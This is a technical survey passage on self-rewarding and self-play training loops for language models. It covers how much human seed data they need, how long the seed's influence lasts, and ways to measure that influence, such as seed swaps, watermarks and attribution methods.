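A loop can replay its original seed. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the SERL described earlier) starts with 500 human-written questions and draws a quarter of the examples in every question-writing prompt from them. A loop can also use a fixed pool of human examples in every round, whether or not it started from them. The pool can be the seed itself, as in *SPACE* (2025), which reuses 50,000 human answers each round and has the latest model write new answers to compare with them.

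Fresh human data, such as correct answers to questions the loop has just generated, is new each round. Human-written documents are a separate category because they supply facts and subjects but no worked examples of a task.

How long a seed's influence lasts depends on which human examples are put back. In the terse-or-chatty loop described earlier, replaying each run's own seed 10 percent of the time slowed the loss of seed influence. If that 10 percent came from a pool shared by both runs, only about 5 percent of the gap between them would remain after five rounds, compared with 8 percent with no human data. This is because the shared examples pull both runs in the same direction. Human data could therefore maintain a loop's quality while speeding up the loss of its seed's influence.

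### R-Few

R-Few, which Yu, Liang and colleagues built on R-Zero, draws its human examples from a fixed pool taken from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. One version uses a random 1 percent of the set, or about 2,320 items, and the other uses 5 percent, or about 11,600.

The examples enter the loop in two places. Whenever the Challenger writes a question, its prompt contains zero to five human examples, chosen at random. The Solver then trains on human and generated questions together, keeping those it answers correctly roughly 30 to 70 percent of the time. The human questions carry extra weight in the Solver's reward so that the Solver doesn't forget them.

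The table gives average scores over nine tests, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full WebInstruct set.

| Training | Human items | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent | 2,320 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
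| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few with 5 percent of the data beat General-Reasoner, which trained on all of it. However, the whole lead came from one test, the AMC mathematics competition, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight tests, R-Few averaged 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. On the smaller model, training on the full dataset still scored 3.6 points higher than R-Few.

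AMC also accounts for half of the 1 percent version's gain over R-Zero on the larger model. The gain averages 0.8 points over the other eight tests. Still, the 1 percent version scored higher than R-Zero on eight of the nine tests at both model sizes. The exception both times was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which the 5 percent version did clearly better.

The two loops differed more visibly in the questions they generated. In R-Zero, the diversity of questions, measured by their two-word sequences, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose again, but the questions also grew far longer, which can inflate this measure. In R-Few, both diversity and length held steady.

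Questions from both R-Zero and R-Few became harder for the original Qwen3-8B-Base to answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute this to wordier questions in R-Zero and to questions that needed more reasoning in R-Few. Comparing questions of equal length would test this explanation.

Another experiment ran the loop with human items from one subject at a time and tested the resulting models on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Items tended to help most with their own subject. Mathematics was the most useful overall. It was strongly linked to physics, and business was strongly linked to economics.

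This comes close to comparing seeds, because it changes the subject of the human items while keeping the loop the same. It suggests that a developer can steer what the model gets better at by choosing the items. But the items were available in every round and the Solver trained on them directly, so the results don't show how long their influence would last if they were removed.

### What else R-Few changed

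Human examples are only one of the differences between R-Few and R-Zero. R-Few also adds a short SFT warm-up that teaches the Challenger to follow the required format when prompts get longer, and a curriculum of medium-difficulty questions for the Solver.

The warm-up and the curriculum both matter. On the five mathematics tests, the larger model averaged 67.6 with R-Zero and 71.0 with the 5 percent version of R-Few. Removing either the warm-up or the curriculum lowered R-Few's average to 69.1, which erased more than half of its lead even though the human examples were still there. The warm-up might also have helped keep questions short. The paper also mentions a term that rewards questions for resembling the human ones, but its reward formula doesn't contain one, so it is unclear whether the loop used it.

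The "1 percent" is a share of WebInstruct, not of the Solver's training data. It comes to 2,320 items, about 13 times as many as Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks. The Solver trains for 100 steps with a batch size of 512. If that means 512 questions per step, it trains on 51,200 questions in total, and using each item in the 5 percent pool just once would account for nearly a quarter of them.

None of the reported runs removes only the human examples, and none trains on the 1 or 5 percent without self-play. Ordinary training on a few thousand good questions may therefore explain much of the improvement.

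### Human answers without the other changes

Yu, Mou and colleagues varied only the seed examples, but they tested question writing without any training. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does test training, and it includes the baseline that R-Few lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions, some with known answers and some without. When the answer was unknown, the reward was based on the model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers.

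Trained on 1,000 questions with correct answers, the model averaged 39.4 percent on six mathematics tests. Simply adding self-training on 3,000 questions without answers raised this by only 0.6 points. The best method that used no correct answers had the model mark its own work on 45,000 questions, and it reached 38.3 percent, slightly less than the model trained on 1,000 questions with answers.

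Yang, Zhu and colleagues raised the average to 42.6 percent by selecting which questions without known answers to train on. During training, they track how often the model's answers to each question match the correct answer or, if it isn't known, the majority answer. Of the questions without known answers, they train only on those whose match rate changes much as it does for questions with known answers. The known answers therefore served partly as a guide to which of the model's own labels to trust.

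In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of new answers obtained during training. Their Qwen3 models trained on majority votes, improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Performance stayed stable when they left out every question on which the majority was wrong, so wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse. They then corrected a limited number of the wrong labels. This prevented the collapse when they chose the labels that most distorted training, but not when they chose labels at random.

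The distortion is the distance between the weights produced by the majority vote and those produced by the correct label. Suppose the model answers a question four times, giving 12 three times and 15 once. The vote rewards 12. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each 12 gets a weight of 0.58 and the 15 gets −1.73. If the right answer is 15, the correct label reverses every sign, and the distance is 4. If the right answer is 9, which the model never gave, the correct weights are all 0 and the distance is only 2. By this measure, a human answer is worth more if the model sometimes finds it than if it never does.

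Calculating this distance requires the right answer, so the full method trains small classifiers to predict the distance and obtains answers for 20 percent of the questions. With those answers, it consistently beat plain majority voting in mathematics and logic.

### Replaying the seed is not enough

SeRL's 500 questions come without answers, and the model rewards itself by majority vote. A round is one pass over 7,500 generated questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 47.6 percent to 52.6 percent in three rounds, then levelled off without collapsing and was 52.0 percent after six.

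The seed questions can't be the whole reason for that stability. Fang and colleagues also ran a self-rewarding loop that wrote its questions by the same method, from the same 500 seeds. In this loop, the model scored its own answers against a guide and was then trained with DPO. Accuracy fell to 42.4 percent, then 38.3, then 32.7. The small model was a poor judge. Agreement between its scores and a check against the correct answers reached 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.75 for majority votes.

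SeRL itself collapsed when the researchers removed a filter that keeps only questions on which 20 to 80 percent of the answers agree. Accuracy dropped to 11.6 percent, and the model began ending its solutions with "The final answer is: 0", even after correct reasoning. All these loops had human questions in their prompts throughout, which could keep the subject matter close to the seed's but couldn't correct a bad reward. Fang and colleagues didn't run SeRL without the seed questions, so it is unknown how much those questions contributed to the scores.

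### Old examples, invented ones and retrieved ones

*AnE* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to continue training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, after an initial round on seed data. The seed was very large, with 500,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 80,000 for reinforcement learning.

Reusing the same seed for three rounds soon stopped helping. Yu, Mou and colleagues say this is probably because examples suited to an early model become too easy for a later one. In another set of runs, a model about ten times larger wrote new questions and solutions based on the seed. For two rounds this worked better than reuse, but performance fell noticeably in the third.

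The paper's own method, Anchor Evolution, finds questions that the model fails on every attempt. The larger model turns each failure into a few search terms, which the loop uses to retrieve similar items with known answers from an existing collection of 24 million. The average score on eight tests rose from 57.2 percent before the first round to 59.9, 60.5 and 61.9 percent after the first, second and third rounds.

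GPT-4o checked 1,000 of the added examples from each round. It found faulty reasoning or wrong answers in 6.5, 9.3 and 7.8 percent of the invented examples in rounds one, two and three, and in less than 1 percent of the retrieved ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues blame these errors for the drop in the third round. But the error rate was lower in the third round than in the second, so the errors can explain the drop only if their damage builds up over time.

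Anchor Evolution also trains on hints from the larger model, which makes the three-way comparison harder to interpret. Another test, lasting one round, compared equal amounts of different kinds of added data.

| Added data | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Existing items chosen at random | 54.1% |
| Items invented by the larger model | 57.8% |
| Existing items matched to the model's failures | 59.9% |

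Real items chosen at random did more harm than invented ones. Even the matched items lowered the average slightly when the researchers mixed in only a small fraction of them, but the benefit grew as they added more. This experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a small amount of real data is enough. It also started with far more human supervision than a typical self-training loop, and it measured reasoning about images.

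### Documents as raw material

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a self-play loop human-written text but no human-written questions. One model plays two roles. As Challenger, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. As Reasoner, it has to answer the question without seeing the passage. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Reasoner is right half the time.

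The Challenger can generate harder questions from the same passage as training goes on. Given a text about the scale of the solar system, an early version produced a question about the diameter of the Moon. A later version produced a question about how far away a star must be if an alien moon exactly covers it during eclipses.

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8 to 44.9 percent on eleven tests, compared with 39.5 percent for R-Zero. In a separate comparison, the loop reached 43.9 percent with documents and 40.7 percent without them. This 3.2-point difference is the closest thing to a measure of how much the human text helps, but it combines two effects. The documents supply material that the model might not have generated, and answers that don't depend on a vote among the model's own outputs.

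The kind of text mattered too. The model averaged 53.4 percent in mathematics and 29.8 percent in general reasoning with only mathematical web pages, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 percent with only general documents. Two runs of the same loop can therefore differ by 9 points in mathematics because of their human-written source documents, which fits the subject-by-subject results from R-Few.

Each human-written passage can run to almost 6,000 tokens, so 20,000 of them could contain up to 120 million. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the loop still depends on human-produced text.

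### Fresh data and diversity

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) measured how much fresh data it takes to slow a loss of diversity. The researchers trained a very small model on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". They trained a new model from scratch in each of 50 generations.

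When each model learned only from its predecessor's output, the loop was repeating a single expression by generation 39. In another version, each generation added new data to the training set and kept all the earlier data. Diversity still fell by about 36 percent when all the added data was machine-made, and making 1 percent of each addition new human examples had no visible effect. The drop in diversity shrank to 22 percent when human examples made up 10 percent of each addition, and to 11 percent when they made up 25 percent.

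The "fresh" expressions are program-generated stand-ins for human data, and each figure comes from one run of a model with 10.6 million parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a large language model would need. But they show that keeping the original data may not be enough to preserve variety, even when no data is discarded.

Briesch and colleagues also tried different seeds without fresh data. One contained only true expressions and another only false ones. About a fifth of the first generation's output did not match its seed's truth value. That share shrank until the first loop produced only true expressions and the second only false ones. The gap between the two loops in the share of true expressions therefore grew from around 60 percentage points to 100, so the seed's influence became stronger while diversity fell in both.

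The kind of human data can matter as well as the amount. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) repeated this training with different human datasets and found that a more varied vocabulary made the drift away from human text worse, while more varied meanings and higher quality reduced it.

### How small a dose helps

The smallest amount of human data shown to have a reasonably clear benefit is the roughly 1,000 mathematics questions with correct answers that Yang and colleagues used in their experiments. R-Few used 2,320 items and scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than R-Zero in mathematics and general reasoning, but the warm-up and curriculum may be responsible for much of that improvement.

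SeRL used even less, starting from 500 medical exam questions without answers. It raised the small Llama model's MedQA score from 53.4 to 56.9 percent, almost matching the 57.2 percent from training on all 10,200 questions with answers. This result doesn't show how much worse the loop would do without any human questions.

All these results concern questions with definite answers. The experiments did not test whether a small amount of human data helps with advice, letters or other open-ended requests, where the tone and judgement in the seed data matter most.

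## How to measure how long the seed's influence lasts

None of the experiments described so far gives a half-life for the human seed's influence in a self-rewarding loop. Most of the methods for estimating one already exist in research on privacy, copied models and the choice of training data. The table compares four approaches, and its last column shows how far researchers have taken each one in the work covered here.

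| Method | What it detects | Cost | How it misleads | Furthest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed swap | Any measurable difference that the choice of seed causes | Several full runs from each seed | Chance differences between runs can look like seed influence | Two seeds over ten rounds, compared on one measure and without a classifier |
| Distance from the seed | How far the outputs have moved | One run | Two models can both move away and still differ | Five generations, measured from a starting model and not from a human seed |
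| Planted marker | Whether that marker survives | A marked run and an unmarked one | The marker may fade faster or slower than useful habits | A planted preference over ten rounds, and watermarks over one or two stages of training |
| Attribution | Which seed examples mattered | Saved checkpoints and heavy computation | Most versions leave out the effect of generated data | Predictions checked over two rounds, on simulated robots |

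### Swapping the seed

A seed swap follows the definition of seed influence directly, because it changes the seed and keeps everything else the same. In a self-rewarding loop, it could work like this:

1. Collect two seeds of equal quality. For example, one group of people answers 3,000 requests tersely, another answers the same requests chattily, and blind raters check that the two sets are equally good.
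2. Run the loop five times from each seed, with the same pretrained model, prompts and settings but different random numbers.
3. After every round, have all ten models answer the same new requests.
4. Train a classifier to name the seed behind each answer, using four runs from each seed. Test it on the remaining two runs, then repeat with other runs left out.
5. Convert its accuracy to a score of 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

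The numbers in this example are invented. Over four rounds, the classifier's accuracy is 0.95, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.61, which gives scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.36 and 0.22. If the influence shrinks by the same proportion each round, the logarithm of the score falls in a straight line. On the best-fitting line, each round's score is 0.62 times the previous round's, so the half-life is log 0.5 / log 0.62, or about one and a half rounds.

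That estimate is imprecise. With 200 test answers, the standard error of the last accuracy is about 3.4 points, which doubles to about 7 points when accuracy is converted to the score. Raising or lowering the last score by that amount changes the half-life to 1.8 or 1.2 rounds.

The seed's influence is harder to measure if some of it never fades. This may happen if the loop replays its seed, for example, and the score should then level off above 0. The next table shows two curves fitted to the same invented scores, one that fades to 0 and one that levels off at 0.10.

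| Round | Score | Curve that fades to 0 | Curve that levels off at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 6 | | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 10 | | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The first curve fits slightly better, but both are within two percentage points of every measured accuracy, so four rounds of data aren't enough to tell which is right. In the second curve, the part that fades has a half-life of only 1.2 rounds, but the total influence lasts much longer. The curves predict accuracies of 51 and 55 percent at round 10. Roughly 900 test answers would usually be enough to distinguish them, if the only error came from which answers were sampled.

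The half-life also depends on how much text the classifier gets at once. Suppose it judges 25 answers from one model and takes the majority verdict. If its errors are independent, the same four rounds now give scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.94 and 0.74, and the influence hasn't halved by round 4. Both results are valid, because a habit that is hard to spot in one answer can be obvious in 25. Anyone who publishes a half-life should therefore also report how much text the classifier got at once.

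Scores can also rise. In the earlier bullet-point example, the gap between the seeds nearly doubled before it disappeared, so a half-life fitted to the first two rounds would be meaningless. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) treats a loop with no outside signal as a chain where each model depends only on the last. In such a loop, a rising score would mean that the influence had become easier to see, as in the sharpening example.

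### How close researchers have come

Guo and colleagues compared two seeds but didn't use a classifier, and the closest thing to one comes from research into copied models. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied two small models trained on the answers of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had since trained these models further and released twelve descendants, ten of which had gone through reward-based training or self-play without any new text from R1.

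Jang and colleagues reduce each answer to sequences of parts of speech, such as "determiner, adjective, noun", which depend less on the subject than words do. They average these into a profile for each candidate teacher and drop the patterns that all candidates use about equally often. A candidate's score is then

Z = (student's average distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those other distances

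If the student's distance from R1 is 0.30, the other candidates average 0.40 and the spread is 0.05, then Z is −2. The student is unusually close to R1, by more than R1's general similarity to other models would explain. The method picked R1 for all twelve descendants on each of four sets of test questions, two in mathematics and two in conversation. It also correctly found no sign of R1 in the two original models, which predate the copying.

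This is good evidence that a style can persist through a lot of later training. It doesn't measure seed influence, because R1's answers are machine-written and there was no second set of models trained on another teacher. Picking the right teacher from a list also doesn't show how strong the remaining influence is.

An older classifier based on similar patterns did much worse, identifying nine of the twelve descendants on mathematics questions and only one on conversation. On conversation it also failed to identify both of the models that had just learned from R1, so its low score there is not evidence that the teacher's style had almost vanished. A seed swap needs the same check in round 1, when the difference between the seeds should be plain.

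### Controls

Two models from the same seed will differ by chance, and a classifier trained and tested on the same pair of runs could learn those differences. The design therefore tests the classifier on runs it hasn't trained on. As a further check, researchers can split the five runs from one seed into two groups and give the groups false labels. If the classifier scores well above 0 on new runs with false labels, something other than the seed is raising its score.

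Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, shows how many runs such a comparison needs. He compared two ways of choosing generated text for retraining, with five three-round runs of each, and measured how quickly the models got worse at predicting human text. He then reassigned the ten results to two groups of five in all 252 possible ways and counted how often the gap was at least as large as the one he observed. He found no reliable difference, but his simulation showed that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about twice the usual variation between runs.

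A seed swap with five runs per seed could also miss a real influence. With three runs per seed, the same test has only 20 possible groupings, so its p-value can't go below 0.1, however different the seeds are. A null result from a few runs is therefore weak evidence that the influence has gone.

Fixing the random numbers used in training appears to take less computation than measuring the variation between runs, but it makes the test too sensitive for this purpose. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that a fixed starting point and data order leave the training data as the only source of variation. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that anyone who could replay such training exactly could still detect an early example 97 percent of the time, dozens of passes through the data later. Almost any change to the seed data would leave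 a permanent difference of this kind, and comparing that difference with the ordinary variation between runs shows whether it is large enough to matter.

The classifier needs retraining every round. Armstrong's classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.1 percent after another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0 percent after a rewrite in a different style. Random guessing would get about 14 percent. A similar classifier trained on examples of the rewriting was right at least 99.3 percent of the time, so the evidence was still in the text, but the first classifier hadn't been trained to recognize it in its new form. If a loop changes its style every round, a classifier trained only in round 1 could make the seed's influence appear to decay rapidly when it hasn't.

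Researchers need to compare answers of similar length, because self-training often makes answers longer and a classifier may rely on length alone. They can report the difference in length separately. Truncating long answers is a poor substitute, since a classifier could detect the missing endings.

All the models should also answer the same set of requests, so that a difference in subject isn't mistaken for a difference in style. *Imprinting* (2026) applied this idea to training data. It kept only the science and mathematics questions that every teacher model had answered correctly at least once, then trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. The students therefore trained on identical questions, so differences between them couldn't come from the subjects or from wrong answers. The same filter could help make two seeds equal in quality.

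A fixed set of requests can't show the seed's influence on topics, so the researchers could have each model write 1,000 new tasks and compare the mix of subjects. To test the judging standard, they could have every model rank the same pairs of answers. If, hypothetically, judges from the same seed agreed on 90 percent of pairs and judges from different seeds agreed on 80 percent, the choice of seed would account for 10 points of disagreement. The result would be three curves, for topic, style and judgement, and their half-lives might be quite different.

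The full design takes ten runs of four rounds each, or 40 rounds of training where a developer would normally do four. This expense is probably the main reason the design remains a proposal for self-rewarding loops, although it should be affordable with small models.

### Distance from the seed

Measuring distance needs only one run. Researchers can convert the seed answers and each round's answers into embeddings and track the distance between the averages. They can also adapt the learnable information gain of Wang, Li and colleagues, who fit a small language model to the previous round's text, by fitting the small model once, to the seed. The distance in round t is then

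D = average loss per token on round t's text − average loss per token on unused seed text

The unused text matters because the small model will have partly memorised the text it trained on. Without the unused text for comparison, even new writing by the seed authors would seem to have drifted.

Distance from the seed can't show that its influence has gone, because it leaves out what would have happened with another seed. In another invented example, a small model fitted to seed A has a loss of 2.0 on unused text from that seed. By round 4, its loss on text from the seed A run is 2.6, so that text has moved 0.6 from the seed. This distance is the same whatever a run from seed B produces. If the small model's loss on text from the seed B run is 3.1, the choice of seed still makes a difference of 0.5. If that loss is also 2.6, this measure shows no difference between the seeds.

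A small distance is just as ambiguous, since pretraining alone can bring a model close to its seed. If a model repeats only the seed's most common phrases, its text can be easier to predict than the seed, which makes D negative.

Comparing a self-trained model only with its starting point mixes the effect of self-training with the effect of further training in general. To separate the two, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained two lines of models for five generations, one on its own text and the other on fresh human text, with the same amount of data and the same settings. They measured each model's perplexity on new human text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. By the fifth generation, the self-trained version of a small model, Pythia-160M, had 2.13 times the perplexity of its counterpart. For the larger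 Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was 1.46.

Their main experiment also shows that measurements of a model's internal activations can mislead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. An autoencoder trained on the original model described the later self-trained models less and less accurately, and updating it for each generation largely fixed this. In Pythia, however, tests that used only the few most useful features still did worse than before, while tests that used all the features recovered. The information was still there but had spread over more features. A researcher who tracked a seed habit through one feature could easily mistake this spread for forgetting.

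### Planted phrases and watermarks

A planted marker makes the seed easier to recognise. The simplest marker is a rare phrase added to some seed examples and searched for in every round. Jagielski and colleagues used this approach to study how quickly models forget. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had seen the planted examples, then continued training both on ordinary data. They count an example as forgotten after k steps if a chosen attack then detects it no more often than a set rate.

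For language models, they planted random strings and measured

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

The rank comes from sorting all the possible strings by how easily the model predicts them. With 1,024 possible strings, exposure is 10 if the planted one comes first, 5 if it comes 32nd and 1 if it comes 512th, halfway down the list. This measure doesn't require the model to write the string, so it can detect a trace long before or after the string would appear in an answer.

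A language model with 110 million parameters forgot its strings within 10,000 training steps, even those that had appeared in training up to 100 times. In a speech recognition model, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps and to about 2 after another 40,000. Strings that appeared more often took longer to fade. In an image model, examples from just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate also took longer to fade, because later updates were too small to overwrite them. This could affect SPIN, because Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate in later rounds.

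These models continued training on ordinary data, not their own output, so the results don't show how many rounds the seed's influence would last in a self-training loop. Jagielski and colleagues also point out that a failed attack can't prove that a model has forgotten, since a better attack might succeed. A random string is also an odd stand-in for a human habit, because later training is unlikely to reinforce it, whereas a courteous tone can recur in thousands of generated answers.

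A watermark is spread more evenly through the text. In the version that Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the model writing the text favours green tokens. A second model trained on this text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same tokens, an effect they call radioactivity.

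Researchers had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers by the Self-Instruct method, then trained the first Llama model on them. With access to the trained model's probabilities, they could detect the watermark even when only 5 percent of the training text had it, with a p-value below 0.00001. The test is sensitive because it covers so many tokens. By chance, about 25 percent of tokens would be "green", meaning the watermark favors them, which is 56,250 out of 225,000. If 25.5 percent are green, there are 1,125 extra, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million tries.

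Watermarked prompts can cause false positives in the test. Even when Sander and colleagues counted each sequence only once, one version of the test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text. The false positives disappeared when they also excluded tokens whose two preceding tokens already appeared together in the prompt. A test of a self-training loop would need both corrections in every round.

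The p-value is also a bad measure of how much influence remains. Sander and colleagues trained a watermarked model a second time, on human text from Open Assistant, and the average p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The exponent nearly halved, but if both tests covered the same number of tokens, the excess of green tokens fell by only about 30 percent, because the exponent grows roughly with the square of the excess. The excess is therefore a better basis for calculating a half-life.

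People can't write with this kind of watermark, so a developer would need a model to reword the human seed, which changes it. The strength of the trace also depends on factors unrelated to the seed's importance. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists the share of watermarked text, the model's size and the fine-tuning method. More generated data can also make a teacher's hidden traits easier to find in a student, according to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026). A loop that generates more text each round could therefore seem to be regaining its seed's influence.

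*TextSeal* (2026) confirms that watermarks pass from a teacher to a student that trains on its reasoning. The natural next step would be to follow a watermark from a seed through several rounds of self-training, as Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten rounds. The result would show only how long the marker lasts, and the seed's other influence could last longer. For example, if the marker is a strange phrase, a judge might reject it in round 2 but keep applying the seed's standard for years.

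### Attribution across rounds

A seed swap can show that a seed matters, but not which of its examples do. To measure each example's effect directly, a developer with 175 seed tasks would have to rerun the loop 175 times, leaving out a different task each time. Attribution methods try to estimate those results from a single run.

The classic tool is the *influence function*. If a model has N training examples and has fully minimised its average loss, removing example z changes its parameters by approximately

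(1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. Finding an average is the simplest case. Suppose 100 numbers have a mean of 10 and one of them is 30. With a loss of half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient is 10 − 30, so the formula predicts that removing the 30 lowers the mean by 0.2. The true change is 0.202.

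*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why the formula breaks down when training has several stages. The formula treats the final model as the best fit to all its data at once and ignores the order in which the data was used. A model later trained on a second dataset may no longer fit the first one well.

*Unrolled* methods start with a small change to one example's weight and calculate how each later update passes that change on. An exact calculation requires keeping or recomputing every intermediate version of the model. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, instead divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each one, so six saved checkpoints were enough in their experiments. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates the influence almost exactly for a single fixed run, and *Data Attribution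 via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends that approach to many test questions at once. According to *MathaMAGICal*, how well this approach works depends on the training recipe, because the calculation needs training to respond smoothly to small changes.

All of these methods hold the training data fixed. In a self-training loop, a different seed would have led to different generated data, so they miss part of the seed's effect. Suppose each round passes on 30 percent of the difference between two seeds through the weights and another 50 percent through the generated text. The difference then shrinks to 80 percent of its previous size each round, with a half-life of about three rounds. A method that holds the text fixed would measure only the 30 percent and put the half-life at about 0.6 rounds. After three rounds, 51 percent of the difference would remain, but the method's estimate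 would be 3 percent.

In a loop that restarts from the pretrained model, the second round doesn't train on the seed data. A standard method would therefore wrongly assign the seed no influence, even though Guo and colleagues' two runs still differed after three rounds.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model also produces its own training data. They warn that errors from ignoring the problem may compound from round to round. Ordinary gradients can't pass through the random choice of an answer because it isn't a smooth operation. They dealt with this by measuring influence only within a single round.

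Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the calculation across rounds. Although the choice of an answer isn't smooth, its probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, and they use that to estimate how a small change would alter later data. If removing an example shifts the weights, then after each update in a later round

new shift = A × (shift just before the update) + B × (shift at the start of the round)

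The A term is the effect on the weights with the data held fixed. The B term, which standard methods miss, is the effect of the model generating different data.

They tested the method on two simulated robots over two rounds, by removing groups of training examples and retraining with newly generated data. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. For one robot it was 0.192 with both terms and 0.191 without B, and for the other it was 0.218 either way. Generated data therefore seemed to add almost nothing, but correlations around 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained, and two rounds is a short time for effects on generated data to build up.

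Liu, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the B term may not always be so small. It should matter far more in a loop like Self-Instruct, where the model that learns from the generated text has never trained on the seed. They used the version of their method without B to make a language model less toxic, with good results. Nobody in this work has used their method to trace a human seed through rounds of self-rewarding. The judge would complicate this further, since a small change in its scores can suddenly reverse which answer wins.

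Any such estimate would need checking against a real intervention. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) usefully separates the known origin of a piece of training data, a method's estimate of its influence, and the measured effect of removing it and retraining. In a self-training loop, measuring that effect means altering the seed and generating every later round again from it. Attribution could help choose which seed examples to alter.
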